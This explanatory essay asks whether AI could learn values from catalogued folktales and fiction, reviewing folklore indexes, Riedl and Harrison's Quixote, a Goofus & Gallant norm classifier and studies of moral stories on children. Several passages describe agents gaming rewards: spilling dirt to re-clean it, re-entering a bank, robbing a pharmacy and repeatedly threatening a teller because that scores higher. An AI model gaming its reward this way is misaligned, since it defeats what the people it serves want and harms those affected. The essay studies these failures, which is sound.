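# Could AI systems learn human values from a library of cultural stories and archetypes, and what would they miss?

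## What a story library is and how a machine could learn from one

A story library is a collection of narratives that someone has sorted and labelled by plot, recurring episode, character type or moral, so that a machine can use the labels as well as the text. Folklorists have compiled such catalogues since the late nineteenth century, mostly to trace how tales spread. More recently, some AI researchers and forum writers have suggested that myths, folktales and fiction could teach machines what people care about.

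Learning from stories is proposed as a way to keep machines from harming the people they act for, because nobody can write down everything that would count as harm. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual reason, which is that an open world contains infinitely many undesirable outcomes, so a capable agent can obey every rule it has and still defeat the purpose of the rules. For example, a cleaning robot told to leave nothing on the floor might throw out the post. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, remarks that in a perfect world humanity would come with a user manual for computers to scan. Since no such manual exists, Riedl offers the collected fiction of the world's cultures as a substitute. Fiction is plentiful and often shows what people want. The worry is that a machine could have access to every catalogued story and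 still be wrong about what the person it is dealing with wants.

### Some terms from machine learning

In value learning, a machine infers what people care about from data instead of being given rules that describe it. The data are usually people's choices. Someone picks the better of two answers or rates a result, and the system infers which preferences would explain those judgements. This is called preference-based value learning, and it is the main alternative to learning from stories.

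A reward function gives a numerical score to each action an agent tries, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The choice of what to score matters because the agent learns to make its score as high as possible. If a designer awards points for each patch of dirt removed, the agent may learn to spill dirt and remove it again.

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, in two phases, and can use stories in either. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns probabilities to what might come next, and training adjusts the model so that the actual continuation becomes more probable. To predict well, the model must learn to predict the villain's lines as much as the hero's, so pretraining by itself favours neither. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant through examples,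 ratings and rewards.

### What the libraries hold

Entry k27n in Berezkin and Duvakin's *World mythology and folklore* is titled "Tasks of the in-laws". Its full text is one sentence, in which the father or other kinsmen of the hero's wife or bride try to kill him, test him or set him difficult tasks. Neighbouring entries specify who sets the tasks (a king or chief; the Sun, Moon or Thunder; an animal or a fish) and what the tasks are, such as sorting a heap of mixed grain, drying up a body of water or fetching the milk of a dangerous animal.

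The catalogue is the life's work of the Russian folklorist Yuri Berezkin, and much of its value comes from recording where each episode occurs. *Folklore*, by the economists Michalopoulos and Xue (2019), uses a version that covers 2,564 motifs in 958 societies. A motif is an episode or image that recurs in the stories of more than one society, so Berezkin leaves out anything found in only one. The most widespread motif, "Tasks of the in-laws", occurs in 355 of the 958 societies, but the median motif occurs in 18. Eleven motifs occur in exactly two societies. In one of these, the Heiltsuk of British Columbia and the Flathead of Montana both explain the black shells of oysters by a fire that burned the world.

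The catalogue covers some societies more fully than others. It lists 62 motifs for the median society but only one for the Yeyi of Botswana, presumably because few folklorists collected their stories.

An older and finer-grained catalogue is the *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature* by the American folklorist Stith Thompson. *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (2026) puts its size at 46,248 motifs and sub-motifs, drawn from more than 614 collections and arranged under 23 lettered headings, the first four of which are mythology, animals, tabu and magic. The divisions can be so fine that the troll under a bridge, the example in *Finding Trolls Under Bridges* (2022), requires two entries, G304 (troll as ogre) and G475.2 (ogre attacks intruders on bridge).

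The standard reference for whole plots is the Aarne-Thompson-Uther (ATU) index. *The Types of International Folktales* (Uther, 2024) is the latest revision of this system, which the Finnish scholar Antti Aarne began in 1910 and Thompson twice enlarged. Each entry has a number, a title and a plot summary, followed by the main Thompson motifs, other tales that storytellers tend to combine with it, the research literature, and sources for each people among whom it has been collected. Cinderella, for example, is type 510A. To qualify, a tale must be documented in at least three ethnic groups or over a long period. In *Introduction to the Revised and Supplemented Edition*, Uther (2024) concedes that Aarne's scheme suited northern European tales and only partly fits narratives from outside Europe.

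In *Morphology of the Folktale*, the Soviet folklorist Vladimir Propp compared 100 Russian fairy tales and found different characters performing the same acts. A tsar gives the hero an eagle, an old man gives him a horse, a sorcerer gives him a boat, and each time the gift carries the hero to another kingdom. Propp called such an act a function and defined it by its significance for the course of the action. He found 31 functions. No tale has to contain them all, but those present come in the same order. He distributed them among seven roles, including the villain, the donor, the helper and the false hero, and gave each function a short description, a one-word name and a sign. The eighth function, for example, is "villainy", which has the sign A and nineteen varieties, from kidnapping to declaring war.

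An archetype is a recurring character type or story pattern, such as the trickster. The Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung claimed that archetypes are inborn, part of a "collective unconscious" common to all people. Joseph Campbell's *The Hero with a Thousand Faces* (1949) popularised the hero's journey, in which someone leaves the ordinary world, wins a decisive victory among strange forces and comes home changed. Scholars still dispute whether any such pattern is universal.

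Unlike the other sources, *Plotto* (1928) is a manual for writers short of ideas, written by the dime novelist William Wallace Cook. Its principle is "Purpose, opposed by obstacle, yields conflict". Frazier and colleagues took 1,462 plot points from it. In one, a man heavily in debt forges a friend's name on a note to try to save himself from ruin. In another, a man sets out to prove the innocence of a friend accused of a crime.

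Both of these entries include a motive, meaning what the character wants. The folklorists deliberately leave motives out of most of their entries. Propp counted motivations among "the most inconstant and unstable elements of the tale". A stepmother's hatred, a quarrel over an inheritance or simple envy can each get the hero expelled, and the story then continues in the same way. Berezkin does not try to infer a story's moral, and Michalopoulos and Xue point out that words like honesty, patience and courage rarely appear in his catalogue. The catalogue also has no measure of how popular a motif was. Uther says that a tale type's description cannot show its meanings or functions.

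These decisions were reasonable for scholars who wanted to compare tales without reading their own opinions into them, but they are a serious limitation for value learning. Nothing in k27n indicates whether listeners sided with the suitor or his father-in-law, or whether they thought the tasks cruel, fair or funny. The existing labels sort plots, so anyone who wants labels for motives or right conduct has to add them.

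### Rewards, labelled conduct and training text

A library can serve as a source of rewards. Riedl and his colleague Brent Harrison developed a technique, "learning from stories", in which an agent earns reward for behaving as people behave in simple written accounts. They had crowd workers write the accounts. Riedl's paper explains that published fiction would have been harder to use because writers leave out whatever readers already know. A news report of a bank robbery keeps the details that set this robbery apart, so a machine that learned from such reports would never learn what all bank robberies have in common. Stories also contain actions that the agent cannot carry out.

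A library can also supply labelled examples of good and bad conduct. Frazier and colleagues used *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so knowing which character is acting is enough to label the behaviour. The researchers collected 1,387 sentences from strips published from 1995 to 2017 and replaced the two names with pronouns so that a program could not simply look for "Goofus". They trained programs on half of the sentences to judge whether a sentence describes behaviour that conforms to a norm, a shared expectation about how one ought to behave. They meant the result to serve as a prior, which is what a system expects before it has seen evidence about a particular case. They acknowledge that the norms are American.

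Adding such labels to an existing library takes more judgement. To label *Plotto*, Frazier and colleagues first removed racist and misogynistic material, which cut the 1,462 plot points to 900. Five American crowd workers then judged each one, and the researchers discarded any that drew more than one dissenting vote, leaving 555. The instructions asked workers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, but behaviour can be wrong without being surprising, as when a known traitor betrays someone.

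The remaining use, and the most direct, is to train a language model on the stories themselves. A developer can use the labels to choose which stories to include and how often to repeat them, or add the labels to the text as commentary on what the characters wanted.

Much of this material, though, is already in the web text that developers use to train language models. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, measured how much of it the models retain. They picked 27 roles from Thompson's index, such as the supreme sky god and the sun god, found the matching figure in each of ten cultures, and tested 18 openly available models. When they asked in English for a figure's name, the models were right 26 per cent of the time on average, and the best model was right 43 per cent of the time. When the models could choose from ten names,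 the average was 67 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. They also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it identified a figure's culture 79 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a classifier given only the spelling of the name.

The models contain much more mythology than they produce on request. They reliably name Zeus, Jupiter and Thor, but name Finnish, Slavic, Egyptian and Chinese figures much less often. Chelombitko and colleagues link such skews to pretraining text that is mostly English-language web pages. Their largest model has about 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is small by the standards of the leading laboratories, and naming a god is very different from following a story. Still, the result suggests that simply adding more myths may not fix the problem, since the models often contain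 the names but don't produce them.

Language models can also do some of the sorting. *Large language models for folktale type automation based on motifs* (2025) used a model to look for motifs in 13 versions of Cinderella and found its answers satisfactory when compared with human judgements, before moving on to 77 versions, 44 of them European. Access to the stories is no longer the obstacle, and a label that a model could have produced itself gives it little new information. The open question is whether sorting, labelling or emphasising certain stories changes how a model uses what it has already learned.

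### What has to be true for the proposal to work

The proposal depends on a chain of three links, and any one of them can break while the others hold.

A machine can learn values from stories only if the stories reflect what people want. But storytellers also aim to hold an audience, frighten children away from the river, or flatter a patron. Many tales of murderous fathers-in-law are poor evidence that people wanted such relatives. The link between stories and what people want can at least be tested, and Michalopoulos and Xue have compared Berezkin's motifs with survey answers about trust and risk.

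The machine must also understand the human motives and feelings that the stories reflect. A program can correctly file a tale under category k27n without knowing why the suitor puts up with his treatment, or what a real suitor would mind. Propp's scheme works equally well whatever the characters feel, which shows how far plot analysis can go without that knowledge.

Finally, the machine must act on what it has understood. Understanding people does not make anyone considerate of them. A good con artist, for example, understands his victims very well. The three uses of a library differ most on this point. An agent that earns rewards for imitating stories may behave acceptably while understanding almost nothing of the reasons. The *Goofus & Gallant* programs judge sentences and do nothing else, so their judgements affect behaviour only if someone connects them to an agent. A language model may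 be able to explain at length what the suitor, the bride and her father each want, but that does not show how it will treat a user who wants something else.

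## The case for learning values from stories and archetypes

Most people can tell when someone has behaved badly in a queue, but few could write rules for queueing that are complete enough for a machine to follow. Such values are tacit, meaning people act on them without stating them. Riedl and Harrison (2016), in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, hypothesise that a machine able to read and understand stories "can learn the values tacitly held by the culture" the stories come from. Children learn these values from years of examples. Riedl told the radio programme Science Friday that robots don't have a lifetime in which to do this, and proposed using stories to pass the experience on.

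Riedl expects to find tacit values in stories because writers put them there without trying. He said on the programme that storytellers "really cannot help but to instill" the values they cherish, especially in their protagonists. He treats fictional characters as people acting out their culture's values in everything from eating at a restaurant to saving the world.

One difficulty is that writers skip the ordinary parts of life, where most of these values apply. Riedl's partial answer is that stories often turn on something unexpected, from which a reader can infer the norm. If a diner finishes his meal and climbs out of the lavatory window, a reader can infer that diners are expected to pay, even if the author never mentions it. But the reader has to recognise that leaving by the window is unusual. Someone who knew nothing about restaurants might conclude that people normally leave that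 way. The inference works best for readers who already know most of the custom, which is truer of today's language models than of any system in 2016.

### What stories add to watching people

The natural alternative to learning from stories is to have a machine watch what people do. A camera in a pharmacy would record customers standing in line and paying, and a robot could copy them. But the recording would not show why they wait and pay, or what the others would think of someone who cut in line.

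Stories often give the reasons for what characters do. Riedl notes that they can make explicit "the normally unobservable mental operations and thought processes of characters". One of his examples is the legend in which the young George Washington admits to his father that he chopped down a cherry tree. Someone who saw only the confession might suppose that his father had caught him or that he hoped for a lighter punishment. In the legend he confesses because he will not lie, and his father praises him, so the listener learns why he did it and that both the act and the motive are good.

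The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno liked the proposal, telling Vice in *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil* that fiction gives access to other people's inner lives. Novelists invent those inner lives, so a machine would learn what writers think moves people.

Watching people is also a poor way to learn what they should not do. Nobody can demonstrate not stealing, because a person who isn't stealing is just doing something else, and few researchers would ask volunteers to steal. Fiction is full of theft and betrayal, usually with some sign of what the author or other characters think of it. Riedl told Vice that no large collection of moral and immoral behaviour exists, but that stories provide "a lot of examples of good guys and bad guys".

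Those signs can mislead. Robin Hood is a hero and a thief, so an agent that learned to copy protagonists would learn to rob the rich.

Stories also take little effort to collect. Harrison told WABE, in *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, that teaching an agent values by demonstration or criticism would take a lot of human effort, whereas stories "are plentiful". Developers have since trained language models on vast numbers of stories, so obtaining the text now takes almost no extra effort. Producing good labels still does, as the work on *Plotto* showed.

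Riedl would prefer to use every story a culture has produced, from the Bible to science fiction, anti-heroes included, and look for the average behaviour. He told Vice that anyone who curates the stories is claiming to know "better than all of society what is right". Moreno doubted that developers could avoid filtering, since they make judgements at every point in building such a system. The average is also an odd target, because it reflects the conduct writers describe most often, and they describe plenty of things they disapprove of. Even a perfect average of what a culture approves of could misrepresent what a particular member values.

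### Writing as a record of reactions

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He wants machines to be unsure what people want and to learn it mainly by observing people's choices. Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, is hopeful partly because there is so much evidence to learn from. He expects machines to read everything people have ever written, most of which is about "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it".

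The people getting upset are the important part. A set of Russell's lecture slides also lists evidence of human behaviour together with evidence of people's attitudes towards it. A machine that learned from both would not have to find the hero and copy him. Robin Hood's robberies make the sheriff furious and the poor grateful, and both reactions are evidence of what people mind and welcome. Diaries, court reports and letters of complaint, which have no hero or moral, would work as well. Russell's argument therefore doesn't need the weakest assumption in Riedl's, that a culture approves of what its protagonists do.

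Russell also expects a machine to recognize the motive behind bad conduct. He imagines a passport official who takes bribes to feed his family and send his children to school. A machine that understood him would help him send his children to school instead of copying him and taking bribes.

He admits that the record is lopsided. After the talk, he said that books are mostly about kings, princes and "elite white male people doing stuff". People also seldom write about conduct that bothers nobody, so a machine that learned only from complaints would know a lot about betrayal and very little about ordinary pleasant days.

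Russell has since suggested that a machine could combine reading with watching. It would get a general prior about human preferences from books, then refine it when dealing with a particular person, such as a vegan. This is probably the most defensible version of the case for stories, because they only have to be a better starting point than ignorance, and the individual can correct them. It fails if the prior is so strong that the system explains the corrections away.

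### Proposals built on archetypes

Some forum writers want to pick out a small set of patterns to stand for the whole library, an approach Riedl distrusts. *Research proposal*, an entry for the AI Alignment Awards competition, argues that people recognise intentions subconsciously, through Jungian archetypes, and that stories are "more universal in human thought than goals". It claims that goals and rewards will always produce the same failures, so developers should replace them with complete narratives. Jungian scholars or analytical psychologists would decide what counts as archetypal and evaluate the results.

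Dropping goals is harder than it sounds, because a language model trained on narratives still has prediction as its target. The author acknowledged not having tested the proposal. One commenter compared it to building a bridge out of jello, asking whether archetypes are "too squishy and malleable to build a safety critical system out of". The commenter also complained that the plan had no quick checks to show early on whether it was failing.

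The objection about malleability is serious. Readers can see the same trickster as a thief, a fool or a benefactor. If two Jungians label his story differently, engineers have no way to tell whether a model has learned the right lesson from it. The author plans to hire specialists to define the data and admits that suitable ones would be hard to find, which tends to support the commenter.

The same author later ran a small test, called Archetypal Transfer Learning, on GPT-2-medium, a small language model from 2019. The author had an OpenAI model write 549 stories from a single prompt, about an AI named Guardian that helps people and promises to shut itself down by saying "activate Oath" if it becomes too smart for them. After further training on the stories, GPT-2-medium activated the shutdown protocol in 386 of 1,000 trials.

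This is thin evidence that the model had acquired any values. The prompt for the stories required the phrase, and one of the author's test questions contained it, so GPT-2 may only have been continuing a familiar text. Many of its outputs also drifted to games, where Guardian is a common name. And although the test grew out of the Jungian proposal, it did not test Jung's archetypes. The author had found that traditional Jungian patterns would not get a system to shut itself down willingly, and had made up new ones for that purpose, such as a "solutions-seeker".

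In *Myth as Alignment Substrate* (2026), Aaron Baker, a newcomer to the field, draws on Campbell, who he says found selfless love, courage and sacrifice for the community in myths everywhere. Baker regards these values as the product of long selection for whatever holds groups together. He would encode them twice in each unit of data, once as a myth that people can read and once in a form for the machine, so that each version backs up the other. He also proposes a read-only "seed" drawn from mythical archetypes to preserve the most important material from one generation of models to the next.

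The moderators of LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety discussion takes place, rejected Baker's post. They suspected that a language model had written it, judged it below their standard for AI content, and said that new users' links to outside papers tend to lead to crackpot material or machine-made speculation. Baker had disclosed that Claude helped him write the post. The moderators were mostly judging the submission rather than the idea, and Baker is right that a model trained on human text is already full of mythic patterns. But he reports no test, so nobody can tell whether his encoding would change how a model organises them.

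AI systems could also learn values from moral sayings. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the British writer C. S. Lewis collected sayings from Egyptian, Babylonian, Hindu, Chinese, Norse and other sources and called their common content "the Tao", which includes kindness, honesty, justice, and duties to parents and children. A 2026 proposal would put a few such statements at the start of AI constitutions, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. Developers would use the statements as axioms and derive more specific rules from them. A model would treat "cruelty for fun is wrong" as a fact to reason from rather than a preference to weigh against others. Existing training methods would be enough, according to the proposal, which is only an outline and includes no experiments.

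The main argument for learning values from stories and archetypes is that cultures agree on basic values but disagree about how to apply them. For example, Saudi Arabia, one of eight states that abstained on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, objected to its provisions on religious freedom and marriage, not to the worth of justice. But this also shows that agreement on basic values would settle little, because users bring a model particular cases, which is where the disagreements begin.

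Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) make more modest use of the human record in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They generally prefer cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules, and they describe what they want with words such as "virtue" and "wisdom". They expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default because so much of its training text is human. A developer who can count on this does not have to define wisdom from scratch. This approach uses the written record as a source of concepts, whereas the proposal based on Lewis also needs the record to be right. Stories are only part of the training text. Askell and colleagues add that Claude may not always behave as they intend, so they do not assume that a model with the concepts will act on them.

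### Whether moral stories work on children

People tell children fables to teach them how to behave, and supporters of the proposal often appeal to this. In a forum discussion of Riedl and Harrison's paper, one commenter recommends raising an AI the same way, starting with fairy tales where good and evil are plain and adding morally complicated stories only once its morals are secure. The comparison assumes that moral stories change how children behave. Psychologists have tested this assumption, using stories such as George Washington and the cherry tree.

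In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014), an experimenter told each child, aged three to seven, not to peek at a toy and then left the room. Most of them peeked. The experimenter came back, read a story and asked whether the child had looked. The cherry tree story reduced lying, but "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which liars suffer, did not. In *Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), about half of the children who heard a story like the cherry tree one told the truth, compared with around 30 per cent of the control group.

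Lee suspected that the ending made the difference, because Washington is praised for his honesty. In a follow-up, children heard a version in which he suffers for lying, and they lied about as often as the control group (OnFiction, 2014). The original story may have made children value honesty a little more, or they may have worked out that an adult who had just read them a story about a father praising a confession was unlikely to be angry. Either way, the story influenced children who already cared what adults thought, and a machine has no such concern unless training has given it one.

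Sai and colleagues repeated the experiment in China with Chinese stories and 36 children aged five and six in each group, all of whom had peeked. Three confessed in the control group, which heard about a man who gets up early to practise swordsmanship. Five confessed after a story where a father punishes his son for lying about walnuts, and thirteen after one where an uncle praises a boy for owning up to picking his flowers. Honesty stories with happy endings can evidently help, but nearly two thirds of the children who had just heard one still lied. With so few children, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the results are compatible with odds of confessing from 1.6 to 24 times those in the control group.

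In *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025) found that 79 per cent of Chinese children aged seven to eleven were honest after the cherry tree story, compared with 43 per cent in the control group. But the experimenter also asked the story group to tell the truth "just like George Washington", so those children were told to imitate the hero as well as given a story about him. The researchers also counted children as honest if they had not peeked and said so, although these children had nothing to confess.

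Telling children to be like the protagonist may matter a good deal. Sai and colleagues cite earlier work in which positive stories helped only when someone gave children this encouragement. They also cite a Romanian study in which neither kind of story increased confessions, and one from Singapore in which a positive story worked at ages three and four but not at five and six. They attribute the result for the older children to a control condition that itself produced many confessions. Their own experiment measured honesty only in the minutes after the story, so it does not show whether the lesson lasted until the next day.

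Experiments on sharing are no more consistent. Larsen, Lee and Ganea (2017) compared a story about sharing with human characters, the same story with animals dressed in clothes, and a book about seeds. The 96 children, aged four to six, each had ten stickers and could give some away before and after the reading (Education Week, 2017; University of Toronto, *Choosing Dora over Franklin*). Children who heard the story about people gave away more after the reading, while those who heard about animals or seeds gave away less. Within the animal group, children who thought of the animals as human-like shared more, and the researchers suggest that the others did not see the characters as similar to themselves. If that is right, a library of folktales may not teach children well, since so many folktales are about talking animals.

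This may not be right, however. *The animals in moral tales* describes a similar experiment in which 179 children aged three to seven heard a story about either sharing or being busy, with either people or animals as the characters. All four groups gave away more stickers afterwards, including the two that heard about being busy. A rise in giving after a moral story is therefore weak evidence that the moral caused it.

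Personalising a story does not obviously help either. Kruse, Faller and Read (2020), in *Can Reading Personalized Storybooks to Children Increase Their Prosocial Behavior?*, compared a personalised book about sharing with an ordinary one and with a control story. The children retold both sharing stories in more detail than the control story, but those who heard the personalised one shared no more than the rest.

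## How agents trained on stories have worked

Quixote, Riedl and Harrison's first system for rewarding agents that follow stories, learned from short accounts of a bank robbery. Later agents relied on a program trained on *Goofus & Gallant*. These systems are small and old by current standards, but researchers can trace how a particular sentence in a story became a particular reward, which is far harder with a large language model.

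### Quixote and the bank robbery

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, wanted to help non-programmers create video game characters. Their test case, Robbery World, is a simulated bank with three characters: John the robber, Sally the teller and the police. Together they have 97 possible actions, such as showing a gun, opening the cash register and calling the police. A single learner chooses for all three, one action at a time. A run ends when John leaves with the money, the police arrest him or someone kills him.

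The source material was 60 stories that crowd workers had written for earlier research. The workers described how they thought a bank robbery would happen, in simple sentences with one verb each and no pronouns. In one story, John shows Sally his gun and demands the money, she hands it over, he leaves, she calls the police, and he is convicted.

Quixote first grouped sentences with similar meanings and treated each group as one event. It might group "John showed Sally his gun" with "John pulled out a gun", for example. The program dropped sentences that fitted no group, then worked out which events come before others and where the stories diverge. The result is called a plot graph, which Riedl's earlier system, Scheherazade, also produced. The 60 stories yielded about 350,000 possible plots, most of which differed only slightly in the order of events.

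The next step was to connect these events to things the characters can do in Robbery World. Quixote used word2vec, a technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Adding up the vectors of the words in a sentence gives a vector for the sentence, and the name of each action gets a vector in the same way. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. For an event $E$ made up of $n_E$ sentences, the similarity to an action $A$ is the average over those sentences:

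$$\mathrm{sim}(E,A)=\frac{1}{n_E}\sum_{e\in E}\cos(e,A)$$

If the average was above a threshold the researchers chose, the action counted as a match for the event. Quixote deleted events that matched no action. The measure is crude because adding vectors ignores word order, so "John gave Sally the money" and "Sally gave John the money" have the same vector.

Quixote then arranged the remaining plots in a "trajectory tree", in which each path from the root to the tip of a branch was one complete plot. The agent kept track of its place in the tree and earned a reward only for actions that took it to the next event on some branch. Without the tree, an agent rewarded for entering the bank could collect the reward repeatedly by walking in and out.

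An action that advances the plot gets a reward of 2 times its similarity to the plot event, and any other action gets a reward of −1. Suppose a plot has four events: John enters the bank, shows Sally the gun, gets the money from her and leaves. With invented similarities, the rewards would be as follows.

| Action | Similarity to the next event | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| John enters the bank | 0.90 | +1.8 |
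| John shows Sally the gun | 0.80 | +1.6 |
| Sally opens the cash register | no match | −1.0 |
| Sally takes out the money | no match | −1.0 |
| Sally gives John the money | 0.75 | +1.5 |
| John leaves the bank | 0.90 | +1.8 |
| Total | | +4.7 |

If John enters and takes the money from the register himself, he earns 1.8 for entering and then loses 1 each for opening the register, taking the money and leaving, because the next event in the tree is the gun. This gives him a total of −1.2. Harrison and Riedl also discounted rewards by a tenth for each step of delay, but the threatening version still scores much higher, at about 3.7 compared with −0.6. Storytellers left out the two actions at the register, so these match nothing in the plot, but the agent learns them by trial and error because Sally cannot hand over money that she doesn't have.

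For comparison, the researchers trained agents without stories. When they rewarded the agents for reaching the end of a run, the police turned up immediately and arrested John before he had taken anything. When they rewarded the agents for John leaving with the money, he walked in, emptied the register and walked out without dealing with Sally or the police. Neither robbery resembled those the crowd workers had described.

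Training on the stories made the robberies more recognisable, but the results depended on the threshold for matching story events to actions. At 0.8, only three plots remained, and the police disappeared from the robbery because none of their actions matched an event. At 0.7, there were 52 plots, and the agent behaved much as it did when the researchers matched events to actions by hand. At 0.6, there were 2,936 plots, and John kept showing Sally his gun. The looser threshold had created matches that made no sense, so showing the gun counted as fulfilling many different events. Each match earned a reward of at least 1.2, which encouraged the agent to repeat the action.

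Harrison and Riedl counted all of these robberies as "consistent" with the stories, even the one in which the gun is shown repeatedly, which they admitted most people would find unnatural. They called a robbery consistent if its events followed one of the plots used in training. This test is lenient because the training plots are what remains after Quixote deletes whatever it could not match. For example, an agent trained on plots without police passes by performing a robbery without police.

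Quixote was a success for game design, since a robber who threatens the teller is more believable than one who ignores her. But the agent had learned how people tell stories about robberies, not what they want to happen. The crowd workers were not expressing a wish for bank robberies, and a real teller would not want a gun pointed at her. An agent rewarded for following a story is rewarded for whatever happens in it, and in the worked example it earns 1.6 points for frightening Sally, the teller.

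### The errand to the pharmacy

Riedl and Harrison's workshop paper *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* presents learning from stories as a way to give machines values. Its example, quoted in everwas's *How to train a robot to be nice* (2016), is a robot that fetches a prescription for someone too ill to leave home. The robot earns a large reward for getting the medicine and loses a little for every action. If the medicine is worth 10 points and each action loses 1, a robbery that takes four actions scores 6, while queueing and paying in eight actions scores 2.

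The remedy was to add stories in which people run the errand properly. According to Vice, the researchers tested this in a simulation, using stories written for the experiment that were only about going to the pharmacy. Riedl described characters who withdraw money from the bank, stand in line and pay. The agent earned rewards for making the same choices as the people in the stories and lost points for doing anything else.

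These stories carry a norm, unlike the ones about robbery, but the method rewards an agent for following the plot in either case. When Georgia Tech announced *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, it said agents would be rewarded for acting "like the protagonist in a story", but in Robbery World the protagonist is arguably the robber. Whoever chooses the stories decides what good conduct is, and it is hard to see how they could choose well without already knowing the values the stories are supposed to teach.

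Stories about one errand also leave an agent unprepared for events the stories don't mention, such as finding the pharmacy closed. If the rewards work as in Robbery World, nothing the agent does then will advance the plot and it loses a point for every action, so its best policy is to finish as fast as possible. The same incentive made robbery attractive. Riedl and Harrison warned that extreme circumstances might still lead to "psychotic-appearing behavior". Riedl called the technique a primitive first step, best for robots with a limited purpose.

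Even an agent that runs the errand perfectly has learned nothing about the patient, who might have preferred a cheaper brand.

### A classifier trained on a comic strip

Writing a new set of stories for every task takes a lot of work, so Frazier and colleagues wanted a system to learn a general sense of proper behaviour once and apply it anywhere. They used *Goofus & Gallant* to teach it. They compared four kinds of classifiers, which are programs that sort their input into categories. The best was BERT, an early language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text.

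After training on half of the sentences from the strip, BERT classified 90.8 per cent of the other half correctly, up from 61.4 per cent before this training. Twenty human raters scored 81.8 per cent. A correct answer was whatever matched the character in the original strip, so BERT's higher score means that it was better than the raters at predicting which character the *Highlights* writers had chosen, not that it was better at judging good behaviour. Nearly all the sentences that the raters called proper were about Gallant, but they withheld that label from about a quarter of the sentences about him. Many of these may have seemed unremarkable without the rest of the comic.

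A classifier could also score well by detecting that Gallant's sentences sound more cheerful. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* with an existing sentiment classifier. It scored 62 per cent, while a newly trained BERT model scored 94 per cent on the same sentences, so tone alone does not explain the result. But a BERT model trained and tested only on captions with usable pictures scored 73 per cent. It had 655 training captions instead of 832, a difference that hardly seems large enough to explain the 21-point drop. The high scores may therefore depend a good deal on which sentences the researchers use.

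If a classifier is to serve as a prior, its performance on other kinds of story matters more. Frazier and colleagues tested the classifiers on *Plotto* and on sentences from fan-written summaries of science fiction such as *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*, first without further training and then after training on labelled sentences from the new source. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for BERT and for XLNet, a similar language model. The bottom row, calculated from the published error rates, shows roughly what a program would score if it always gave the more common answer.

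| | *Goofus & Gallant* | *Plotto*, no further training | *Plotto*, further training | Science fiction, no further training | Science fiction, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 65.0 | 87.4 |
| XLNet | 84.6 | 54.3 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 83.9 |
| Always the more common answer | 51 | 74 | 74 | 63 | 63 |

Without further training, BERT's accuracy on *Plotto* was no better than that of a program that ignored the sentences, and on science fiction it was barely better. BERT had still learned something from the comic strip, because when it assigned a *Plotto* sentence to the less common class it was right about half the time, although only about a quarter of the sentences belonged to that class. XLNet did better than BERT on science fiction and much worse on *Plotto*, so a developer could not have known in advance which model to use. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement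 Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) later gave the accuracy without further training as 83 and 85 per cent, but the original results reach that level only after further training.

The largest gains came from the additional labels, which people supplied. The researchers had hoped that stories would reduce the need to collect human judgements, but the classifier became reliable on *Plotto* only after crowd workers had judged situations from the book.

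The tests also left out the hardest cases. The researchers kept only 445 of 800 science fiction sentences because they discarded any on which one of five workers disagreed. They allowed slightly more disagreement for *Plotto* but still discarded well over a third of the sentences they had asked about. An agent at work cannot skip situations on which people disagree, and guidance would be most useful in those situations.

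The researchers applied modern values to *Plotto* when they removed its racist and misogynistic entries, before a classifier could learn any values from it. Few people would object to the removal, but the classifier would have been different if the 1928 manual's own author had labelled the entries.

### Agents that use the classifier

In 2021, Al Nahian and colleagues used the *Goofus & Gallant* classifier to influence what agents do. They built three small text-based worlds, each with a task that earns points and some opportunities to behave well or badly.

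In Playground World, the agent can help or annoy its teammates while getting ready for a game. In Superhero World, it has to stop a bank robbery. The quickest way is to beat an informant and shoot the robbers, while a slower way is to do the informant a favour and persuade the robbers to surrender. In Clerk World, it stamps forms at a post office, where helping a customer or colleague means losing the points for one of the forms.

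Crowd workers wrote three descriptions of each action, and the classifier gave a description two scores, one for proper behaviour and one for improper. Two of the agents multiplied the task points for an action by a factor based on these scores. A re-ranking agent left the points unchanged and used the scores to adjust how strongly it favoured each available action just before choosing.

In Superhero World, an ordinary agent rewarded only with points learned the short, violent solution. Both multiplying agents almost always took the longer, peaceful one, and the re-ranking agent took it more than half the time. All of them eventually earned the maximum score, so the peaceful solution took extra steps but didn't lose them any points.

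Good behaviour did lower task scores in Clerk World, and the multiplying agents almost never helped anyone. This is probably because helping a customer earns no points, and zero multiplied by any score is still zero, so the agents gained nothing by helping. The re-ranking agent helped much more often, but earned only about 40 per cent of the best score for the task.

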